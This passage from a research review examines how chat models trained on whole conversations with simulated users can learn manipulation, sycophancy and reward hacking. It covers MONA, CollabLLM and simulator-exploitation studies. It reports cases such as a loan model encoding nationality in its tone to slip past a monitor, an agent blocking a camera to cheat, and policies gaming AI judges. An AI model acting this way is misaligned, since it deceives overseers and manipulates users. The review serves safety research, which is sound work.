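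It is less certain whether training could exploit such a signal. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tested several ways of scoring candidate replies in therapeutic conversations. Optimising predicted long-run retention directly moved that prediction less than half as far as optimising a combination of 26 signals, because candidate replies hardly differed in their predicted effect on retention. Rewarding replies that drew longer messages from users increased users' distress and led them to ruminate. Few of the paper's measurements come from real users, but the retention result suggests that, in practice, an incentive can exist and still be too weak for training to find. The same weakness would also make it hard for a model to learn in training about harm that appears only months later.

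### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some foresight without a long horizon. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the work comes from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t to maximise

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each step. MONA maximises

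r_t + approval of the action at step t

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on, made without observing what happens next. The policy can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways whose benefit the overseer can recognize. The overseer resembles the ideal judge in the analysis by Knox and colleagues, who scores a reply by what it leads to, except that here the short horizon is deliberate and the overseer's forecast replaces the actual outcome.

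The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards:

- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
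- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. The MONA model did not use nationality and scored about as well as was possible without it.
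- **Pushing blocks.** In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. With a long horizon it learned to block the camera and push in two. With a one-step horizon it did not.

The loan task is the closest to manipulation, because the model learned a two-step scheme that the reward for each step did not detect. But none of the tasks included a person whose beliefs or preferences could change, so the case for using MONA against cumulative influence is still theoretical.

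Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve sycophancy, because sycophancy can earn its reward in a single step. If an overseer slightly prefers a flattering reply each time, MONA rewards the flattery each time, and the effects on the user can still add up. The policy also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current reply. MONA would remove the reward for building a user's trust at turn ten in order to exploit it at turn forty, unless the overseer approved of the trust-building itself.

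MONA's effect depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In a further test on the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval. The summaries began to encode nationality again. A chatbot developer who approved replies based on how simulated conversations turned out could reintroduce the same incentive. But an overseer who ignores outcomes may not foresee gradual harm. A rater reading the first compliment to Allan Brooks probably would have missed it. Long-horizon training depends on later rewards being a good measure of how the user fares, while MONA depends on the overseer's foresight.

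MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They suggest that developers who use it choose steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, which in a chat might mean a single reply.

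A later replication found that approval is hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the perfect approval signal in the block-pushing task with classifiers trained on limited data. The best version never blocked the camera to cheat, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, far less often than with perfect approval. The paper suggests that the noisy classifiers may have suppressed good behaviour along with bad. Judging how a reply will affect someone's beliefs over several months is much harder than judging a move in a grid world.

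## Training on whole conversations with simulated users

Developers who reward a reply for what happens later in a conversation nearly always train with a *user simulator*, a second language model that writes the user's messages. Researchers have mostly used simulators to train chat models to ask better questions or explain a topic more clearly. The studies described here did not test for manipulation, but this training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score of the whole conversation.

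### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a typical version of the procedure. They start from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and repeat five steps:

1. Sample a goal. A language model has summarised what the person in each real conversation wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The simulator receives one of these goals, but the policy does not.
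2. Let the two models converse. The simulator writes a message, the policy replies, and they continue until the simulator ends the conversation or each has written five messages.
3. Score the trajectory. Two AI judges read the goal and the whole conversation, and each gives a mark from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two.
4. Assign credit to the replies.
5. Update the policy so that replies with positive credit become more likely and replies with negative credit less likely. The next conversations use the updated policy.

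For the last two steps, Suh and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy holds several conversations from the same starting point, and

credit for a conversation = its reward − the average reward of the group

In its basic form, GRPO gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, which is the conversation's reward minus the group's average. Many versions also divide this difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Without that division, if a conversation with five replies earns 8 and the group averages 6, each reply gets +2, including a misleading third reply that contributed nothing. Over many conversations, such accidents average out. But if misleading replies regularly lead to higher rewards, training makes them more common.

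The simulator acts as the transition rule in a Markov decision process, because it determines which history follows each reply. The policy can therefore learn only about consequences that the simulator produces. If simulated users never become dependent on a chatbot, training cannot penalise the replies that would make a real person dependent.

### Why developers simulate users

One reason to simulate users is that conversations with people are expensive and slow to collect. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 per conversation with their model, and the conversations averaged 28.4 minutes. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 simulated sessions as training data. At the pay and average length in *CollabLLM*, 10,000 sessions with people would cost $100,000 and take about 4,700 hours. A developer would also need new conversations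 whenever the policy changed.

A simulator can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and respond to a different reply, which a person can't do without remembering the first one.

Training with simulated users is also safer, because reinforcement learning works by trial and error and a partly trained policy will sometimes say harmful things. Suh and colleagues list avoiding this risk among the advantages of simulation. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, reports that some reward schemes led simulated users to ruminate or to disclose less about themselves. The researchers decided not to try those schemes on real users, so they could not check whether the simulated results were right.

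### Comparing two whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) extended preference comparisons from single replies to whole conversations. The policy holds two conversations from the same starting prompt, and a judge picks the better one.

When a judge compares two single replies, both follow the same history, so any harm already done cancels out. Training on whole conversations partly fixes this, because two conversations can diverge from the first reply and the judge can prefer the one that left the user better off. Harm from earlier conversations still cancels out. If last week's sessions misled the user, both conversations start from that point, and the comparison does not penalise the policy for it.

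Shani and colleagues then work out how much each reply contributed to the verdict. Leaving out the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the value of reply a after history h is

Q(h, a) = probability that the finished conversation beats one by a rival policy, if the policy gives reply a after h

The reply's credit is Q(h, a) − V(h), where V(h) is the probability of winning before the policy chooses its reply. A reply that raises this probability from 50 to 60 per cent gets a credit of 0.1. A second model learns to estimate V(h). The rival is the current policy, so the rival becomes harder to beat as training goes on. In a simplified setting, Shani and colleagues prove that this process converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the penalty is taken into account.

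For their main experiment, the researchers built a task called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The teacher isn't told how the student prefers to learn, for example through discussion or hands-on activities. The researchers used Google's Gemini Ultra to write example conversations, then trained two smaller models on them to play the teacher and the student. Gemini Ultra also compared pairs of conversations on criteria such as clarity, enthusiasm and the student's participation.

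For models with 770 million parameters, Gemini Ultra rated the best whole-conversation method above single-reply training in 72 per cent of comparisons. For models with 3 billion parameters, the figure was 93 or 95 per cent, as two entries in the results differ slightly. Single-reply training was a reasonable baseline because its judge was told to consider how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation.

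Another version of single-reply training simulated the rest of the conversation after each of two replies before comparing them. It still lost to the best whole-conversation method in 63 per cent of comparisons, according to a smaller AI judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that the simulated continuations become outdated as training changes the model.

No people took part in the experiment. An AI model supplied the example conversations, the training preferences and the final verdicts. Shani and colleagues say they aimed to match Gemini Ultra's preferences, and that human evaluation would be only a proxy for those preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method is good at satisfying a judge of whole conversations, but not that students would learn more.

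The method works equally well for goals that conflict with the user's interests. In a second experiment, the policy played a car dealer trying to sell at the highest price. It learned only from judgments of which of two conversations was better, but got about the same average price as a policy that learned directly from the prices. Shani and colleagues point out that asking too high a price may look like a mistake in a single turn but can be part of a strategy for getting a better price.

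### Scoring a reply by its simulated futures

CollabLLM, from Stanford University, Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology, keeps the comparison between single replies but changes how it scores them. For each candidate reply, a simulator and the policy continue the conversation several times, and

score of reply a = average of R(h, a, continuation)

R, the reward for the whole conversation, is a measure of task success plus an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. This approximates the ideal judge described by Knox and colleagues, but the foresight comes from a simulator and extends only one to three exchanges ahead. An *exchange* is a user's message and the reply to it.

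In one of the paper's coding cases, the reply that loses a single-response comparison leads to the better conversation. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A gives complete code, but it also removes punctuation and common words, which the user did not ask for. Reply B asks how the user wants the text split and how the function should handle errors. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A because it looks more complete.

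A three-turn comparison covers the reply, the user's next message and the policy's reply to that message. After A, the user objects to the extra steps, and the revised code is still wrong. After B, the user answers the questions and the policy writes code that passes the tests.

To see how the scores could work out, suppose that A leads to working code in one of four simulated continuations and B in three of four. With made-up values for the length penalty and the engagement rating,

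score of A = 0.25 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.35

score of B = 0.75 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.25

Training now favours the question, even though the question itself solved nothing.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, and compared it with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. In simulated conversations, the best results on each task rose as follows:

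| Task | With instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the target | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Coding problems solved | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% |

On the document task, rewards that included simulated future turns also did better than the same kinds of reward applied only to the immediate reply. This suggests that the simulation itself contributed to the improvement.

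Wu and colleagues also tested their method with people, which Shani and colleagues did not. They asked 201 participants to write a document with one of three models over at least eight exchanges. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and participants finished 10.4 per cent sooner. Ratings of the original model fell in the later exchanges, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Rewarding later outcomes may therefore reduce passive agreement in some tasks, though the study covered only a single writing session.

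### Which rewards a manipulative reply could raise

Both methods depend on how developers score the finished conversation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, describes a range from simple measures of task success to separate reward models for emotional users with distinct personalities. The main options differ in how easily manipulation could raise the score:

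| Source of reward | How a manipulative reply could raise it |
|---|---|
| Answer checked against a known solution | Hardly at all, because the user's opinion does not affect the check |
| Outcome that depends on the user, such as a purchase or a return visit | Directly, by changing what the user does |
| Outside judge | By looking helpful, or by getting the user to sound satisfied |
| Simulated user's own ratings | By pleasing the user, or by misleading them without their noticing |

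Checking the answer is the safest option, but it works only for tasks with a known solution. Most conversations about a relationship or a user's own theory of physics have none. CollabLLM's reward already adds a rating for engagement to the answer check.

Slingshot studied a reward based on return visits in simulated conversations. The company's preferred combination of 26 signals raised the predicted chance that a user would come back by 1.54 percentage points. Rewarding only replies that the user agreed with raised it by 1.47 points, about 95 per cent as much. Users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. The researchers treat this result as sycophancy and attribute these changes to users disclosing less, not feeling better.

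An outside judge does not become attached to the chatbot, and can mark down a reply that applies obvious pressure. Suh and colleagues showed their judges the user's goal, which helped the judges assess whether the policy had met it. But the judges scored the quality of the responses, not changes in the user. If a policy convinces a simulated user that a poor result is good enough, the conversation ends with a satisfied user and may get a higher mark from a judge. Judges also have biases that a policy can learn to exploit, so Suh and colleagues used different AI judges for their final tests.

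In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used the simulated user's own ratings instead of an outside judge. Before writing each message, their simulator privately assesses the last reply and rates it from 1 to 5. The policy's reward is the average rating over the conversation. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the user's self at each moment judges the reply, so a policy could in principle raise its reward by changing what the user approves of.

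The private assessments came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which inferred them from what real users wrote next. Its instructions limited the assessments to what an ordinary person could check at a glance, such as whether the reply had the right format or covered every part of the request. This is realistic, but a subtly misleading reply can get full marks. Real users criticised the reply in only 14 per cent of cases and praised it in 1 per cent. In the remaining cases they moved on, and Gemini mostly rated these replies 3 to 5. Someone who does not notice that a chatbot is influencing them would also move on.

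The simulated user's ratings worked about as well as an outside judge for training. Before training, a small model satisfied 28.8 per cent of the requirements in a test of real user requests. This rose to 41.1 per cent after training with the judge and 41.4 per cent after training with the simulated user's ratings. Using the ratings also cut the computation by more than half, so developers have a practical reason to use them. But in a separate set of conversations, their correlation with real users' ratings was only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

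*Position* recommends rewarding outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress towards a person's goals, in at least one optional mode of each provider's chatbot. It would be harder to improve these outcomes through flattery than to raise a momentary rating. But regret may take weeks to appear, and most simulated conversations end long before that.

### Multi-turn data with a one-reply horizon

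Training on longer conversations does not always lengthen the training horizon. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) studied whether models answer a question less well late in a conversation than when asked it on its own. An AI judge compared each model's two answers. If there were no gap, the late answer would win half of the comparisons. It won 40.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat and 35.0 per cent for the open model Olmo 3 7B after preference training without multi-turn conversations.

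Adding 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to Olmo's preference data raised the model's score to 41.2 per cent. Adding 20,000 of a slightly different mix raised it to 44.2 per cent, closing about three-fifths of the gap. Graf and colleagues found that multi-turn conversations could help even when they made up less than 5 per cent of the preference data.

This is useful evidence about ability, but not about manipulation. Language models wrote the synthetic conversations in advance. In some, the user's messages followed up on earlier replies, but other models had written those replies, so nothing the policy said could affect the user. Each preference pair compared two final replies to the same history, so this was still a single-response comparison, only with a longer prompt. The test measured the quality of one answer and did not track anyone's beliefs. A model that makes better use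 of earlier turns could use that ability to help a user or to flatter them more convincingly.

### Training length and length of use

The conversations in all of these studies are short:

| Study | Length |
|---|---|
| Naous and colleagues | 3 exchanges |
| Suh and colleagues | Up to 5 exchanges |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 3 exchanges beyond the reply being scored |
| Graf and colleagues | Up to 8 user messages |
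| Shani and colleagues | About 10 turns |

Suh and colleagues limited their simulated conversations to 10 messages because that covers 91 per cent of the conversations in WildChat. This makes their training realistic for a single conversation, but not for a person's whole history with a chatbot. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had an average of about 250 conversations each, many of them not much longer than 10 messages. A developer could simulate each of these conversations at full length and still miss manipulation that builds up across them.

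Five exchanges could still be enough for a policy to learn a quick form of influence, like the one that worked on Bob from the third step, but they are far too few for training to penalise the policy for harm that appears a month later.

A few projects do link sessions. In MultiSessionCollab, a simulated user works through 20 problems in separate sessions of up to 10 exchanges, and the chatbot takes notes on the user's preferences after each one. Mehri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to take better notes, with an AI judge rewarding it for covering every preference the user had insisted on in that session. Using the notes lowered one model's success at the problems by 1.03 per cent without this training and raised it by 3.43 per cent with the training.

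However, the reward did not depend on later sessions, and the simulated users' preferences never changed. Those preferences were about working style, such as wanting a summary at the end. If a user insisted that the chatbot agree with them, the same training would reward the chatbot for remembering that too.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PsyEvo*, go further by updating a counselling chatbot while it is in use. The system remembers earlier sessions with each simulated client and learns which counselling techniques work best for them. It also updates a component that all clients share, at intervals of five sessions. Within a session, the credit for the technique chosen at reply t is

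G_t = r_t + 0.9 × G_(t+1)

where r_t is the score for that reply and the session's overall score takes the place of G after the last reply. The overall score therefore counts for 35 per cent of its value in the credit for the tenth reply from the end. Credit does not flow back from one session to the one before, so a reply that makes a client more dependent next week costs nothing unless it also lowers this week's scores.

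The full system scored 7.68, compared with 7.03 for the unmodified model, but both the clients and the judge were AI models. Learning what works for one person is useful in counselling, but if the reward were for agreement or return visits, the same mechanism could learn which kind of flattery works on that person.

Other simulations that model change over time do not use it as a reward. *Momento* (2026) simulates users whose goals and preferences develop over several sessions, but only to test models. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose beliefs and moods respond to each reply. It trains a model to imitate an assistant that can see those hidden states, but does not reward the model for how the states develop.

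Slingshot's training signal comes from real users and extends across sessions. The company trained a model on logged conversations to predict 39 aspects of what users do next, such as whether they report an insight or return within a certain number of days. This model scored alternative replies to the same history, and Slingshot trained the chatbot on pairs of the best and worst replies. Slingshot was still comparing single replies, but the scores included predictions about what users would do over the following days.

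The company then tested the new chatbot against its existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned the next day was 2.15 percentage points higher with the new chatbot, and the share who returned after a week was 2.60 points higher. Its users also expressed more positive emotion, reported more insights and agreed with the chatbot more often. The researchers did not measure symptoms of depression, because questionnaires are hard to administer at this scale. They argue that people have to come back before a chatbot can help them, and cite an association between use of Ash and improvement in depression. But greater dependence on the chatbot would also bring people back more often, and the test could not distinguish dependence from benefit.

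## How policies exploit simulated users

A policy trained on simulated conversations learns which replies work on the simulated user. *Simulator exploitation* means earning reward through quirks of the simulated user that real users do not share.

Training tends to exploit differences between simulated and real users. If the simulator reacts worse than a person would to some behaviour, the policy drops that behaviour and the error stops mattering. If the simulator reacts better than a person would, the policy does more of the behaviour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an honest answer satisfies both simulated and real users 80 per cent of the time, while a confident bluff satisfies 90 per cent of simulated users and 50 per cent of real ones. Training then teaches the policy to bluff, which raises its success rate in simulation from 80 to 90 per cent but lowers it with real users from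 80 to 50 per cent.

### Why chat models make easy users

The most common simulator is a chat model instructed to play a user. Its developers trained it to be helpful and clear, and it still behaves that way when it plays a user. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such simulators were sycophantic, used a narrow range of words and ideas, and drifted out of character as the conversation went on.

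In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier this makes a chatbot's job. They ran an AI agent based on GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with real people. When leading chat models played the customer, it succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent. With two smaller general-purpose models, the success rate fell to 48 or 49 per cent. With models trained to simulate users, the rate was always within 10.3 percentage points of the human figure.

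Suh and colleagues also describe a role-playing model as nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. A policy that always gets the same reaction can learn a fixed sequence of moves that fails with other users. The role-playing simulators in their tests also hardly ever ended a conversation, so a policy trained on them would rarely lose a frustrated user.

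Simulators trained on real conversations learn only how people respond to the chat models in that data. As training changes the policy, its conversations become less like that data, and the simulator's messages become less realistic. Suh and colleagues warn that the policy can then exploit the simulator's errors.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, work out how far such errors can distort the reward. Let δ_t be the average distance, at exchange t, between the simulator's probabilities for the next message and a real user's. It is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they never overlap. For a given policy and a conversation of H exchanges,

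|real reward − simulated reward| ≤ R_max × [H δ₀ + (H − 1) δ₁ + … + δ_(H−1)]

where R_max is the largest reward that one reply can earn. Early errors count most because they affect everything that follows. If δ is 0.1 throughout and each reply earns between 0 and 1, the total over 5 exchanges can be wrong by at most 1.5 out of 5. Over 10 exchanges the limit is 5.5 out of 10. Over 20 it is 21, which is more than the highest possible total, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

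This is a worst case, and most policies would do better. If the reward comes only at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of exchanges instead of its square. But training selects policies with a high simulated reward, which include those for which the simulator is least accurate. Simulated rewards are least reliable in long conversations, where influence has the most time to build up.

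### Exploiting the user or the judge

A conversation can score too high because the simulated user reacted as no person would, or because the judge overrated the policy's replies. Either error can occur without the other. To tell them apart, developers can run the policy with a different simulated user and keep the judge, or have a different judge score the same transcripts.

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on customer service and office tasks in which a program compares the final state of a database with the correct one. This rules out an exploitable judge, because eloquence does not affect the check. But the agent still depends on the simulated user for information, and could gain by getting more of it than a real customer would give.

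The researchers, from the Chinese company Baidu, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two versions of the same set-up, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user in both. They set DeepSeek's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.1 in one version, so that its messages varied little, and to 1.0 in the other.

The policy trained with the predictable user earned more reward during training, and earned it sooner, than the policy trained with the more random user. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 play the user. The first policy's success on retail tasks peaked at around step 600 to 700 of training and then dropped sharply, which did not happen with DeepSeek as the user. The policy trained with the more random user held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and ended up ahead.

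Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first policy had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers out of DeepSeek. The curves fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the policy had only adapted to one way of talking. In both cases the policy would fail to transfer, but only the first is exploitation in the strict sense. The paper's main result, a success rate of 79.5 per cent, also comes from tests in which DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, as it had in training.

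A policy can exploit a judge even without a simulated user. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model to write the next reply in conversations from a dataset. They rewarded it using a reward model that had learned the preferences of clinical psychologists. They tracked the quality of the counselling with MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations.

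The reward kept rising throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last quarter of training. By the end, about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. The policy also asked many questions and often ended by offering the patient two options. These habits become a fault only when they recur across many replies, so a score for one reply can hardly detect the problem.

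The researchers then tried training on whole conversations. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash played the patient, the policy wrote up to four replies, and the reward was the average of the reward model's scores for those replies. The reward model now had the earlier replies as input, so it might have given the third "Okay" a lower score. But the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on whole conversations did not fix the reward model's blind spots, perhaps partly because it still scored one reply at a time.

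AI models produced the MindEval scores, so the decline does not show that patients would have been worse off. The score for natural, unformulaic language fell the most, from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52, while the score for clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12.

Baldo and colleagues address this by checking for new habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and may write a penalty for something the reward model seems to reward wrongly. Another model then checks every reply, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 points. With this system, the MindEval score averaged 3.84 in the last quarter of training. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons, chosen to correct the known habits, did not work because the policy developed mostly different habits that exploited the reward model.

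The penalties can cover only what a model detects in a sample of transcripts. The model can easily detect the word "Okay", but it would have much more trouble detecting that a user's beliefs moved slightly in each of fifty conversations.

### What happened with real users

Suh and colleagues tested transfer to people directly. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulator. Three simulators were role-playing models. The first made up the user's whole side of the conversation, the second began with a real user's first message, and the third also followed a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was the same underlying model, fine-tuned on the users' messages in 268,636 WildChat conversations.

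They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement with two of the models. Participants saw both replies side by side, picked the better one and continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the first role-playing simulator, against the untrained model | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
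| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained model | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, against the first role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

People noticed no improvement from training with the role-playing simulator, even though the average score in simulation rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of behaviour the policy encountered in training. Their figures suggest that the policy may also have learned what the AI judges used in training score highly. When the same judges scored its conversations with two fine-tuned simulators it had never encountered, it still scored about 12 points higher than the untrained model. On WildBench, a set of real conversations scored by different judges, it beat the untrained model in only 55.4 per cent of comparisons. Some of the 20-point gain was probably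 specific to the simulator, and some may have been specific to the judges. The study was not designed to separate the two, and WildBench differs in other ways as well.

The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended tasks. On WildBench, the model trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the model trained with the first role-playing simulator, and 11.8 points more in role play. The two models did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Conversations about someone's relationship or private theory are closer to the open-ended tasks, so the choice of simulator probably matters a lot for them too.

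The study still has the usual limits of comparing single replies. Each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so most people also talked to a mixture of two models. The 58 per cent win rate measures how often people preferred the model's replies, not how a long conversation with that model alone would have affected them.

### When single-reply training does better

Suh and colleagues also trained a model without any simulator. It wrote one reply to a real conversation history, and the same judges scored that reply. On WildBench, this model beat all three models trained with role-playing simulators, winning between 57.3 and 63.0 per cent of comparisons. It tied with the model trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3 per cent.

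WildBench favours single-reply training because it also scores one reply to a fixed history. In full simulated conversations, the model trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 than the single-reply model, whichever simulator played the user. No people compared these two models.

Lengthening the training horizon to whole conversations replaces most of the real history with a simulator's guesses, and the result was worse when the simulator was poor. Catching delayed harm this way requires a simulator that reproduces that harm accurately, which is much harder than writing plausible messages.

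### Making simulators more realistic

Fine-tuning the simulator on human messages is the remedy with the best evidence, because Suh and colleagues tested the result on people. It also works better with larger simulators. On WildBench, a policy trained with a fine-tuned simulator of 32 billion parameters beat the untrained model in 75.0 per cent of comparisons, compared with 68.4 per cent for a policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator. Larger role-playing models brought no significant gain.

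It is less clear what "realistic" should mean. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with people on nine features of their messages. Policies were generally better when the simulators were closer to people in message length, meaning and when they ended the conversation, but not when they were closer in word length or capitalisation. None of the nine features measured how the user's beliefs change. The simulator also has a fixed goal for each conversation, so it represents someone who wants a task done. It could match people on all nine features and still be far more or less persuadable than a person.

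Wang and colleagues call their version of the remedy *calibration*. The simulator sees the correct answer or target text, and learns from example conversations how a user would react to each attempt. They trained a small Gemma model on two tasks, editing documents and tutoring in mathematics:

| Training | Editing, similarity to the target text | Mathematics, correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
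| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Single replies to fixed histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Conversations with an uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Conversations with a calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the model worse at editing than it was before, and its conversations grew from about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 4,000. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to a simulator that accepts bad edits or gives away the answer. The same kind of simulator helped in mathematics, though, so its flaws don't always do damage. In editing, training with the calibrated simulator beat single-reply training by less than the variation between repeated runs.

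Wang and colleagues describe calibration as grounding the simulator in human behaviour, but their example conversations came from a much larger language model playing the user. The results show that imitating a better simulator helps, and leave open how well the method would work with people.

A simulated user that always has the right answer can't be persuaded that a bad edit is good, so a policy can't use this obvious exploit to earn reward. But because this user can never come to believe something false, training can't penalise the policy for misleading people.

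Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a user simulator on human conversations and also taught it to write private thoughts before it speaks. These thoughts were modelled on a dataset in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The researchers also rewarded the simulator for 13 kinds of awkward behaviour found in that dataset, such as keeping some requirements secret, changing the goal bit by bit and refusing to clarify a request. The three behaviours they name make a user harder to satisfy, which is different from making a user harder to convince.

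Suh and colleagues propose starting the simulator at various points in real conversations and running it for only a few turns, so that its errors have little time to grow. They acknowledge that the policy would then learn less about long-term consequences, which is a serious drawback for catching cumulative influence. They also suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the updated policy, which would keep the simulator accurate but expose people to the partly trained model.

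### Varying the simulated users

Even a realistic simulator can be too uniform. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, describe a failure they call *simulator collapse*. A language model playing a user tends to give one typical kind of response, and a policy trained against it overfits to narrow strategies that exploit this response. The policy then does poorly with other simulators and with real users.

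They tested two remedies. In the first, Verbalized Sampling, the simulator lists possible responses with their probabilities, and one is sampled. This improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9 per cent over training with a single simulator. In the second, the policy trains with a population of simulators that are also learning, so a trick that works on one simulator may fail on another or stop working as the simulators change. This raised the improvement to as much as 14 per cent. Yu and colleagues report a similar gain in a study with people.

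One of the three tests was Persuasion for Good, in which the policy tries to persuade someone to donate to charity. The quoted gains are the largest across all the tests, so they do not show how much the policy's persuasion improved. But success in this task means changing what the other person does, so a remedy for simulator exploitation is also a way to train more reliable persuaders.

Using varied simulators only partly solves the problem, because simulators that differ in tone can still share a weakness, especially if they are all built on similar chat models. Zeng and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which varies a model's wording more than its character. They call this only a first step and suggest using different underlying models, interruptions and personas. Simulators that learn alongside the policy may also develop conventions that no human shares, a risk that Suh and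 colleagues mention, drawing on earlier work on cooperative games.

### Testing on unseen simulators

If a policy does well only with the simulator it trained on, testing it with other simulators should reveal this. Phan and colleagues trained agents in five environments with either GPT-5.5 or their own simulator as the user, then tested them with nine other simulators in those five environments and three new ones. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.10 on average, and the agent trained with their simulator scored 29.54. The second agent scored higher with all nine simulators, by 1.46 to 4.55 points.

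This is good evidence that the second agent had learned something more general. But all nine test users were language models, and five were ordinary assistants such as Claude and Gemini. If most models tend to accept confident claims, a policy that relies on this tendency would pass the whole test.

Results from Suh and colleagues show how this can happen. Testing on unseen simulators correctly ranked the fine-tuned simulator's policy above the role-playing one's. It also suggested that the role-playing policy was clearly better than the untrained model, but people did not judge it clearly better. Such tests can expose some failures of transfer with little effort, but passing them does not show that people will react as the simulators do.

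### Tricks for simulators and tricks for people

A policy trained with simulated users may learn manipulative tricks that work only on simulators, but if the simulator is more human-like, the policy may learn tricks that work on people.

Direct evidence for the first comes from tasks unrelated to manipulation, such as editing and customer service. The evidence on persuasion is consistent with this but comes from simulation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared simulated people whose beliefs followed an explicit probabilistic model with ordinary language models in the same role. Trivial arguments moved the language models too much. A deliberately naive persuader ranked first or second out of six against the language models, but last against the probabilistic model. A policy trained on such language models could therefore earn its reward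 with arguments that would not persuade a person. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also describes simulated targets as often either unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily obstinate.

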